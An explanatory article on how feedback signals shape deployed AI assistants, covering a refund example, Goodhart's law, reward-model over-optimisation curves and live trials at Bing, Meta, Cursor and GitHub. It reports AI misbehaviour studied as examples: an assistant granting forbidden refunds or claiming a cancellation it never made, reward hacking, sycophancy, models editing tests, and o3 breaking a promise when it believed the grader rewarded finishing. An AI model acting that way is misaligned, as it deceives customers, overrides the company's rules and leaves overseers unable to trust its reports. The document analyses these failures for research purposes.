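# Choosing feedback signals for improving deployed AI assistants: user outcomes, human grading and tool-call correctness

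## The three signals and how they change an assistant

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that answers people in conversation and often acts for them, such as by booking flights or sending refunds through a company's systems. To improve its assistant, a company needs a record of which conversations went well. A feedback signal is any recorded measure of the assistant's performance that the company uses to judge or train it.

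Developers mainly use three kinds of feedback signal to improve deployed assistants. User outcomes are what people do during or after the conversation, such as finishing the task, buying something, pressing thumbs-down or leaving. In human grading, people score or compare a sample of conversations against written instructions. Tool calls are structured requests that the assistant sends to another program, such as a booking database. A tool call is correct if the assistant picked the right tool, gave it the right arguments and produced the right result.

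All three signals are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the company cares about. An airline wants its assistant to provide something like honest, competent help within the rules, and log files don't record that directly.

### One refund request, four conversations

Suppose a customer wants a refund on an economy ticket because their plans have changed. They bought the ticket three weeks ago without insurance, and the flight is running as scheduled. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks in which assistants deal with simulated customers, provides the airline's rules for this example. The assistant may cancel a booking only if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. None of these applies, so the assistant has to decline.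 However, the booking system does not check the rules, so any cancellation the assistant sends will go through.

The conversation could go four ways.

- **Refusal.** The assistant looks up the booking, declines and explains why. The customer begs for an exception, then demands to speak to a person, then logs off angry. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a test scenario much like this one, in which the customer keeps pressing and remains exactly as ineligible as before.
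- **Refund.** The assistant looks up the booking, cancels it anyway and returns the money. The customer is delighted.
- **Empty promise.** The assistant writes that it has cancelled the ticket and that the money will arrive in 5 to 7 business days. It has called no tool. The customer is just as delighted, for about a week.
- **Silence.** The assistant does nothing and the customer leaves.

The scores below are illustrative. The tool-call check in the last column compares the booking database's final state with the state it should be in.

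| Conversation | Request closed | Customer rating | Rebooks within a month | Human grade | Tool-call check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | 1 out of 5 | No | Pass | Pass |
| Refund | Yes | 5 out of 5 | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Empty promise | Yes | 5 out of 5 | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Silence | No | None | No | Fail | Pass |

Only the refusal is right, and on the three user outcomes it does about as badly as a conversation can.

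"Request closed" is a completion signal, a record that the user finished the task or that the request ended. The score depends on the exact rule. Intercom, which sells a customer-service assistant called Fin and charges $0.99 per resolution, counts a request as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more. The refusal scores "No" because the angry customer asked for a person. If the same customer had left without another word, it would have scored "Yes". Silence scores "No" because Intercom requires an answer, but a company that counted conversations in which no human stepped in would score it "Yes". The empty promise scores "Yes" unless the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, in which case Intercom takes the resolution off the count. If the customer phones the airline instead, the "Yes" presumably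 stands.

The rating is an accurate record of how the customer felt. It goes wrong as a measure of the assistant because this customer wanted something the airline had not sold them. Rebooking is a conversion, a record that the user took an action the business wants, and here one might object that the policy is at fault: if refunds bring people back, perhaps the airline should give more of them. Perhaps it should. But that is a decision for whoever sets the fares, and an assistant that drifts into granting refunds because its ratings go up has made the decision for them. (Another user outcome, engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the assistant, is missing from the table because an airline has little reason to want long chats about refunds. The maker of a general chatbot may feel differently.)

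A careful human grader with good instructions judges all four conversations correctly. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which generates awkward test cases for assistants that call tools, contains a suitable instruction: when a booking meets none of the conditions, the assistant must deny the cancellation and give the specific reasons, without cancelling anyway or escalating unnecessarily. The grader also needs to see the booking and the log of tool calls, because the customer can see exactly the same words in the refund and the empty promise.

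The tool-call check passes three of four conversations, two of them wrongly. It compares each result with a reference answer, which is a stored correct answer, tool call or end state. The reference answer here is an unchanged booking, so an assistant that lies or does nothing can pass because it leaves the booking unchanged. These are false passes, meaning bad results scored as good. The same flaw lets an agent that does nothing pass tasks in a published benchmark.

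A company can tighten the check. Barres and colleagues list several criteria that a task may combine, including whether the expected tool calls appear in the record and whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true. Requiring the assistant to look up the booking would fail both the silence and the empty promise. An assistant that looked up the booking and then lied about the refund would still pass, so the check also has to cover what the assistant told the customer.

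Tightening the check brings the opposite error, a false fail, in which a good result is scored as bad. The same airline policy lets customers pay to change cabin on any booking not yet flown, and it lets the assistant cancel business-class bookings. An assistant that sold the customer an upgrade and then cancelled the ticket would follow every rule to the letter but fail the check, though the airline might not consider this a good result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions a real case in which a model failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the policy that served the user better. Anthropic advises grading what the assistant produced rather than the path it took, because assistants regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

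### What each signal covers and costs

The signals also differ in more practical ways. The comparison below draws largely on the strengths and weaknesses that Anthropic lists for different evaluation methods.

| | User outcomes | Human grading | Tool-call checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Closing, rating, buying, leaving | The conversation, ideally with the tool log | The calls, and the records afterwards |
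| Who decides | The customer, often without meaning to grade anything | Raters or specialists with written instructions | Code, and whoever wrote the reference answer |
| Delay | Seconds for a rating, weeks for a rebooking | Slow turnaround | Seconds |
| Share of conversations covered | Nearly all for closing and buying; a self-selected few for ratings | A small sample | All prepared test tasks; live ones only where the right result is known |
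| Cost | Low once logging exists | High, more so where only experts can judge | Low per run, but someone must write and maintain the tasks |
| Reference answer needed | No | No, though instructions are | Yes |

Reference answers are harder to get in live traffic than in a test. A test's designer invents the customer and so knows in advance that the booking should stay as it is. In live traffic, nobody has worked out the right end state for the customer, and anything that could do so reliably could have handled the request in the first place.

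Companies can run only a weaker check on every live call. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, separates three levels of feedback: whether a tool call succeeded, whether the assistant completed the task correctly, and whether the interaction met the user's goal. Automatic validators usually supply the lowest level by comparing outputs with an expected format. The forbidden refund passes at that level because the cancellation call has the right format and the booking system accepts it and pays the refund. Someone has to compare the call with the policy to find the error.

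For the middle level, where code cannot decide, AWS recommends an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models after their initial training, describes the basic method, which is to give a model judging instructions, the user's request and two candidate responses, much as one would with a human rater, and ask which response is better. A judge can also score a single conversation against a list of requirements. It can read far more conversations than any team of raters, but its verdicts are only predictions of human grades, which are themselves a proxy. Anthropic recommends calibrating the judge closely against human experts and allowing it to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

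### Four uses of a signal

The harm a flawed signal does depends on how the company uses it. The uses below run from light pressure to heavy. Pressure here means how hard a process searches for behaviour that scores well.

The lightest use of the signals is to monitor live traffic for faults, with staff investigating when a signal changes. If the closing rate jumps because the assistant has started making empty promises, an engineer who reads a few dozen conversations alongside the tool logs will probably find out why. The assistant changes only when a person changes it. With a bad proxy, staff waste time and miss faults. Even with a good one, users encounter the problem before the company does.

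The company must next decide whether to release a new version. It can run the version through stored test tasks and run an A/B test, in which users randomly get one of two versions and the company compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a typical sequence for ChatGPT: stored tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety tests that can block a launch, and then a small A/B test that measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

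Choosing the version with the better numbers is a form of search, and so is adjusting a version until it passes. But there are few candidates, and chance is often the bigger worry because an assistant behaves differently from run to run. An assistant that correctly declines the refund three times in four will decline it three runs in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a single pass on the refund task is weak evidence that customers will get the same treatment every time.

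The signal puts more pressure on the model when it selects training data. In the method that Lambert calls rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each request, often 10 to 30 or more. A scorer gives each response a number, the company keeps the response with the highest number, and the model trains on the winners. Suppose the four airline conversations are the candidates. The customer rating gives the refund and the empty promise the same top score, so the model learns some of each. The database check gives three conversations the same top score, so lies and silences go into the training set alongside correct refusals. Only the human grade selects the refusal alone. In any single round, though, selection can only choose among things the model already does.

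Reinforcement learning removes most of that limit. It is training that makes higher-scored behaviour more likely, and in this use the signal serves as the reward. For tool calls, code can compute the reward directly at the end of the conversation. Human grades are too slow and dear for that, so developers train a reward model, a model that predicts the signal and can therefore score new responses automatically. When the grades are comparisons between pairs of responses, the usual choice, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a score r and sets the probability that a grader prefers A to B at

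P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the graders' choices.

The assistant then writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the assistant's internal parameters θ. In Lambert's notation the change has the form

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s),

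where π(a | s) is the probability that the assistant produces response a in situation s, the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely, and Ψ is a number for how good the response was, commonly measured against the average. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The loop then starts again with the altered assistant, often for thousands of batches or more.

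Using a signal as a reward relies on it most heavily because the training repeats. Suppose the assistant makes an empty promise once in a thousand refund requests, and the reward is the predicted customer rating. That conversation scores far above the refusals around it, so the next version makes empty promises slightly more often, which gives the algorithm more of them to reinforce. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If the reward is the database check instead, the easiest way for the assistant to hack it is to say nothing.

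To limit how far training changes an assistant, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the assistant's outputs drift from those of the model it started as. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning still drifts much further by this measure than picking the best of N responses does. Developers also combine several signals into one reward, and the weights matter. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for GPT-4o. Within days it was withdrawing an update that had made the model noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or useful.

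## What theory predicts when an imperfect measure is optimised

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of a kind of failure that economists described decades before chatbots. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it as a means of control. Companies routinely improve products by optimising imperfect measures, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is false if taken literally. The theory is useful because it gives conditions under which optimising an imperfect measure stops helping.

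### How much of a high score is real

Take any signal and write a conversation's score as

S = V + X,

where V is the conversation's true value to the company and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A conversation scores 3. How good is it? V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average neither accounts for more of the 3 than the other. Their expected values must add up to 3, so each is 1.5. When the variances differ, the formula for normal distributions is

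E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error variance is three times the variance of V, the same score of 3 implies a true value of only 0.75.

Selection still works under these assumptions, but the score overstates the gain. If the company keeps the best of 30 responses, the winner scores about 2.9 on average and has a true value of about 1.4, where a perfect measure would have found one with a value of 2.0. A version selected from many will therefore tend to perform worse after launch than its score suggested, especially if the test was small, because X includes both sampling error and grader error. Shrinking the score by the fraction in the formula corrects for this. If one version's score is based on 200 conversations and another's on 20,000, the correction can change which one ranks first.

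This depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand triggers a fault in the scorer that adds 10 points, while the rest behave as before. If the company keeps conversations that score at least 3, about 6% of them have faulty scores, and the average true value is about 1.7. If it raises the threshold to 6, about 99% have faulty scores, and the average true value falls to 0.03.

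Heavy-tailed errors cause this problem at every scale. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the true value V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, raising the selection threshold without limit brings the expected true value of the selected conversations back to the average for all conversations. If X has a light enough tail and V has no ceiling, the expected true value grows without limit instead.

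Heavy tails also undermine the usual safeguard, a penalty on drift. Developers normally base this penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². If an assistant changes its habits so that errors above a million occur once in 10,000 responses, its average score rises by about 200 points. The change adds less than 0.002 nats of drift, so the penalty would barely discourage it. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, the same gain would require at least 20,000 nats.

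"Catastrophic" here means that the company ends up no better off than when it started. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, where the discrepancy is the difference between measure and goal. Harm is easy to picture when value tends to fall as error rises. The airline customer's rating is an example, because granting the forbidden refund both earns the five stars and breaks the rules.

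The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring but limited. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. The researchers then searched for strings with extreme scores. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. But these were small models, and the researchers think value and error are probably not independent in practice. A bounded signal, such as a star rating or a pass/fail check, cannot have heavy tails, but totals of money spent or messages sent can, because a few users may account for much of the total.

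### Four ways a measure fails

The remedy for an error depends on its source, which cannot be determined from the error's size. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure.

The halved score is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. This happens with every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, nonetheless rates it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, because Bayes' rule can be used to correct for it.

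Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the assistant's behaviour outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Suppose graders compared replies of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model fitted to their choices may still reward extra length at 2,000 words, even though customers stop reading well before that. In this case the learned formula was too simple to stay accurate beyond the lengths the graders saw. In other cases the relationship between the measure and the goal changes. An assistant that passes fewer customers to human staff is probably improving while the rate falls from 60% to 30%, but at 0% it is failing to transfer people with real emergencies. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

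In causal Goodhart, the company improves the measure without getting closer to the goal. Conversations that finish in two turns usually end well because easy requests are both quick and solvable. If the company rewards short conversations, the assistant will cut the hard ones short, which won't make the requests any easier.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. A customer who discovers that threatening a one-star rating gets a fee waived will threaten again. A vendor whose income depends on closed requests has a reason to make human help hard to find. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for incentive problems like the vendor's. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

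*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional kind is little like what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection seems right, because the relationship between the measure and the goal doesn't break down when a score of 3 turns out to be worth 1.5. The categories still help a company choose a remedy. It can correct for the noise behind a regressional failure by calculation, but an extremal failure requires fresh grades on the new assistant's output, and a causal failure requires an experiment. Against an adversary, the company may have to keep part of the measure secret.

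### The over-optimisation curves

This theory does not predict how soon optimising an imperfect measure starts to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) investigated that question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to grade every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human graders with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels. When they optimised an assistant against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

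Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. The fitted curves were

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how fast the true score improves at first and β how strongly the improvement decays. A little calculus gives the turning points. Best-of-n selection peaks at d = α/2β and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has lost its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

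Selection also limits how far the assistant drifts. Choosing the best of n responses produces a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so d, the square root of that divergence, is about 1.6 for the best of 30 and only about 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning can keep increasing d. In these experiments, larger proxy models gave higher peak gold scores. A penalty on drift worked much like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance.

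By 2024 many developers were training assistants directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact equation. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

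This work offers limited help to a company deciding how many human grades to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not yield an explicit law for its effect. The gold model also stood in for human graders, so the curves leave out any gap between what graders choose and what serves the customer. Still, a company can optimise a live product past the peak, as Meta probably did with the failed twelfth version of one of its chat models.

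### Effort drawn from what nobody measures

The curves represent quality as a single number, but real work has several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between one task whose output the employer can measure and another whose output it cannot. The employee will put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus and does not mind how it is split. If the employer offers a bonus on the measured task, the employee moves all their effort to that task, however small the bonus, because only that task earns extra money. If the employer badly needs both tasks done, it may therefore do best to offer no bonus.

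A language model doesn't get tired, so the argument carries over only where the tasks compete for something. They often do, because a drift penalty limits how much the assistant can change and some tasks conflict outright. For example, closing a request quickly can mean skipping the question that would have revealed the wrong booking. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a toy assistant that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it games the scorer, and how severely. Under a fixed limit on drift, once the average score is high, the assistant loses less of that score by letting quality fall than by gaming less often.

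Tasks can also help each other, in which case rewarding the measured one improves both. An assistant that learns to look up the booking because a tool-call check requires it will probably also explain the policy more accurately. The multitask argument therefore applies only to pairs of tasks that compete, and the company has to find out which pairs do.

### When a short-term measure can replace a long-term outcome

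Companies often train on a closed request or a thumbs-up because what they want, such as a customer who stays for years, arrives too late. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. They call the early measure a surrogate, and Ross Prentice set out the classic test for one in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Once one knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must add nothing to the prediction of the final outcome:

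P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Suppose an airline tries a new assistant that closes more requests, partly by making empty promises. The figures are invented.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests closed | 60% | 75% |
| Closed customers who rebook | 80% | 68% |
| Other customers who rebook | 40% | 40% |
| All customers who rebook | 64% | 61% |

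Under both assistants, customers whose requests are closed rebook more often than other customers. The new assistant closes more requests, yet fewer of its customers rebook. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Prentice's test detects it in the second row, because customers with closed requests rebook at a different rate under the new assistant.

There is a precedent in medicine where improving a predictor of death increased deaths. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

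A single early measure rarely captures the whole effect of a change, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). The analyst fits a model to historical data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, then uses the prediction as the outcome in a new experiment. In a Californian job-training trial, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The airline could include closure, ratings, repeat contacts and payment disputes in such an index, and the last two would detect many empty promises.

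The method assumes that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the measures in the index, and that the historical relationship between those measures and the outcome still holds. An A/B test between two similar versions may satisfy both assumptions. Training on the index puts the second at risk, because it selects for behaviour that scores well, which may include behaviour absent from the historical data.

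### What a model learns about its scorer

Besides being shaped by training, a capable model may represent the process that scores it and act on its beliefs about what that process rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

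Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, separated the influence of a grader's preferences from that of users' preferences by changing what a model believed about them. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one Python coding style and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model obeying anyone, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. If both copies then lean towards the style their grader supposedly prefers, the grader's preferences influence them more than the users' preferences do.

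The researchers applied this to four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's choices at later stages favoured the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

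A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the first set and 9% when it believed the second. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

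Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, went from 2 to 15 points after similar training. The result for o3 comes from a single run on short coding tasks, and the researchers warn that a chat model may behave differently. Even so, it makes a high score on an honesty test less reassuring, since the model may be honest because the test appears to reward honesty.

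*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of why training might favour reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the scorer wants, over ordinary skill. Suppose a company divides 10,000 training updates evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced by about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 kinds of task, it is reinforced by only about 10. Reward-seeking can be reinforced by all 10,000 in either case. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking outcompete narrow tricks even if it starts out very rare. Developers add variety to stop models from learning such tricks, so this precaution could also encourage reward-seeking.

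*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this sort of argument quantitative. Van der Weij and colleagues split the change in a trait's frequency during training into measurable pressures, and they tested this framework on several training pipelines. They aim to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

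### Predictions for each signal

Theory predicts that user outcomes will be most misleading as a feedback signal where customers want something they should not get, or cannot tell whether they got what they wanted. Training on case closures or ratings should raise those measures while repeat contacts, disputes or repeat business fail to improve, and the gap should widen as training continues. Using the same measures once, to choose between two versions, should do much less damage. Totals of spending or messages carry the extra risk of heavy tails. Ratings and long-term retention rising together through many rounds of training would be good evidence against the more pessimistic predictions.

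When an assistant is optimised against human grades, its quality should follow the over-optimisation curve, rising at first and then falling. Random disagreement among graders should mostly make the gains smaller, but shared blind spots, such as favouring long answers or being unable to see the tool log, should eventually reverse them. Collecting fresh grades on the assistant's latest outputs should delay the decline.

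Tool-call checks have little random noise and no heavy tails, so theory predicts other failures. The checked records should improve while unchecked work, such as telling the customer the truth about a refund, stagnates or declines wherever the two compete. Once a model finds a way to pass a check without doing the task properly, training should reinforce it quickly, because a false pass gets the same reward as an honest one. These checks also resemble the coding tests on which Højmark and colleagues found reward-seeking, in that the rule is definite and a model can often guess it. More varied tasks should reduce dependence on any one loophole, but they may also teach the model to look for the check.

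## Live trials that trained on clicks and accepted edits

In theory, using a flawed user outcome once, to choose between two versions, should do much less damage than training on it, provided the measure usually rises with quality. But at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, two important business measures once rose because the product had got worse.

### Worse search results, more revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had long-term goals of increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by those measures the company should have released the bug to everyone.

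People searched more because they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now compared well with the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

They looked for a better measure by splitting the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

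A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenter decides how many users see each version, so an A/B test can't measure a version's effect on users per month. Searches per session are ambiguous because they may rise when people are struggling and fall when people give up. The remaining measure is sessions per user, which should rise with quality because satisfied people come back.

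Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 searches in each, or 20 searches. A bug that raises searches per session to 2.3 lifts the total to 23. If the average user then gradually cuts back to 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 18.4. A short test could easily end before that decline and show only the increase.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments. Microsoft had good reason to keep running experiments rather than rely on staff intuition, since only about a third of the ideas it tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

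### Training on clicks

Meta has used clicks as a reward to train the model behind its Text Generation tool, which suggests variations on an advertiser's ad. The advertiser then picks which ones to run. Early versions of the model had learned only to imitate curated examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was trained on past ad performance.

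The data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. Because only the text differed, the researchers could attribute differences in click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) to the wording. They built about 7 million pairs of texts, marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as preferred, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these pairs, as developers do with human comparisons.

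The reward model identified the text with the higher click-through rate in only about 57% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This result is better than it sounds because the labels are noisy too. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per text. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and get 2,000 views each, the better one will record the higher rate only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would disagree with about a third of such labels.

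AdLlama's training also produced the over-optimisation that theory predicts. The reward kept rising, but after a certain point the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The model also tended to write ads that were too long, so the researchers penalised length as well as drift. Even with millions of click comparisons, they still needed a small round of human grading, along with a second reward model trained on different data, to decide which stage of training to release.

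In a 10-week A/B test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjusting for advertisers' histories, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. Without that adjustment, total clicks divided by total views was about 13% higher. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13.2% for the adjusted figure.

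Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though not more ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variations may also account for some of the extra clicks, because they gave Meta's delivery system, which favours the variations that perform best, more texts to choose from.

The trial shows that training on clicks can beat imitation. It included no model trained on human grades or purchases, so it doesn't show whether clicks are a better signal than either.

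Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions, which were too rare to give a usable signal, but they still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That is right if the additional clicks led to purchases as often as the old ones did. If purchases per click fell by a little over 6%, advertisers with the same number of views sold no more than before. Ads that promise more than the shop delivers could have this effect, a risk that other researchers have studied in simulated sales contests. The trial also didn't measure how well AdLlama followed advertisers' instructions about tone, or whether Facebook's users saw a narrower range of ads.

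AdLlama trained on a fixed set of old, human-written ads, so it could not exploit users' reactions to its own output. Advertisers also had to select every text before it ran. Both safeguards limited the harm that a bad reward could do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead trains its models repeatedly on how users respond to them.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trained the model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

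Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only when p is above 25%. If acceptance adds a to the reward and rejection subtracts b, the threshold is b/(a + b), so the company sets how readily the assistant shows suggestions by choosing a and b. The full reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

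The right threshold depends on how much of the programmer's time is at stake. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive it for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Suppose reading a suggestion takes v seconds and waiting for it takes w. Writing the code by hand would take t seconds, while tidying up an accepted suggestion takes e. Showing the suggestion saves time on average if

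p(t − e) > v + w, or p > (v + w)/(t − e).

If reading a suggestion takes 5 seconds, waiting for it takes 1, writing the code by hand takes 30 and tidying an accepted suggestion takes 6, the threshold is (5 + 1)/(30 − 6), or 25% again. A suggestion that takes longer to check needs a better chance of acceptance. But Mozannar and colleagues could hardly predict reading time from Copilot's logs, so they had to decide when to show suggestions based on the chance of acceptance alone.

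Cursor's training method estimates how the current model's choices affect its reward, so each training step needs data from that model. Cursor therefore repeatedly releases a version, collects responses and trains the next one. Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all the benefit came from seeing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell by about 30%. This improvement is useful, but someone who saw only the higher acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that the model was helping with more of the work.

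### What acceptance leaves out

Acceptance rates favour short suggestions, because the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a model they had trained to predict acceptance from the logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used the model to pick the fragment most likely to be accepted. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the chosen fragment ended within the first fifth of the available text for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word).

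Every fragment was correct but incomplete, so picking the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance often meant choosing the opening of an answer over the complete answer. The bias may partly reflect the short suggestions that Copilot had happened to show, and it did not appear when the prompt contained only a description of the problem.

GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. It originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept as well. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long completions full of comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary commentary. Programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters from the eventual model, and its acceptance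 rate was 12% higher.

Acceptance also depends on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in industrial data that a suggestion was more likely to be accepted when the developer and project had a history of accepting more. Differences in acceptance rates between teams may therefore reflect the teams' habits rather than the quality of the suggestions.

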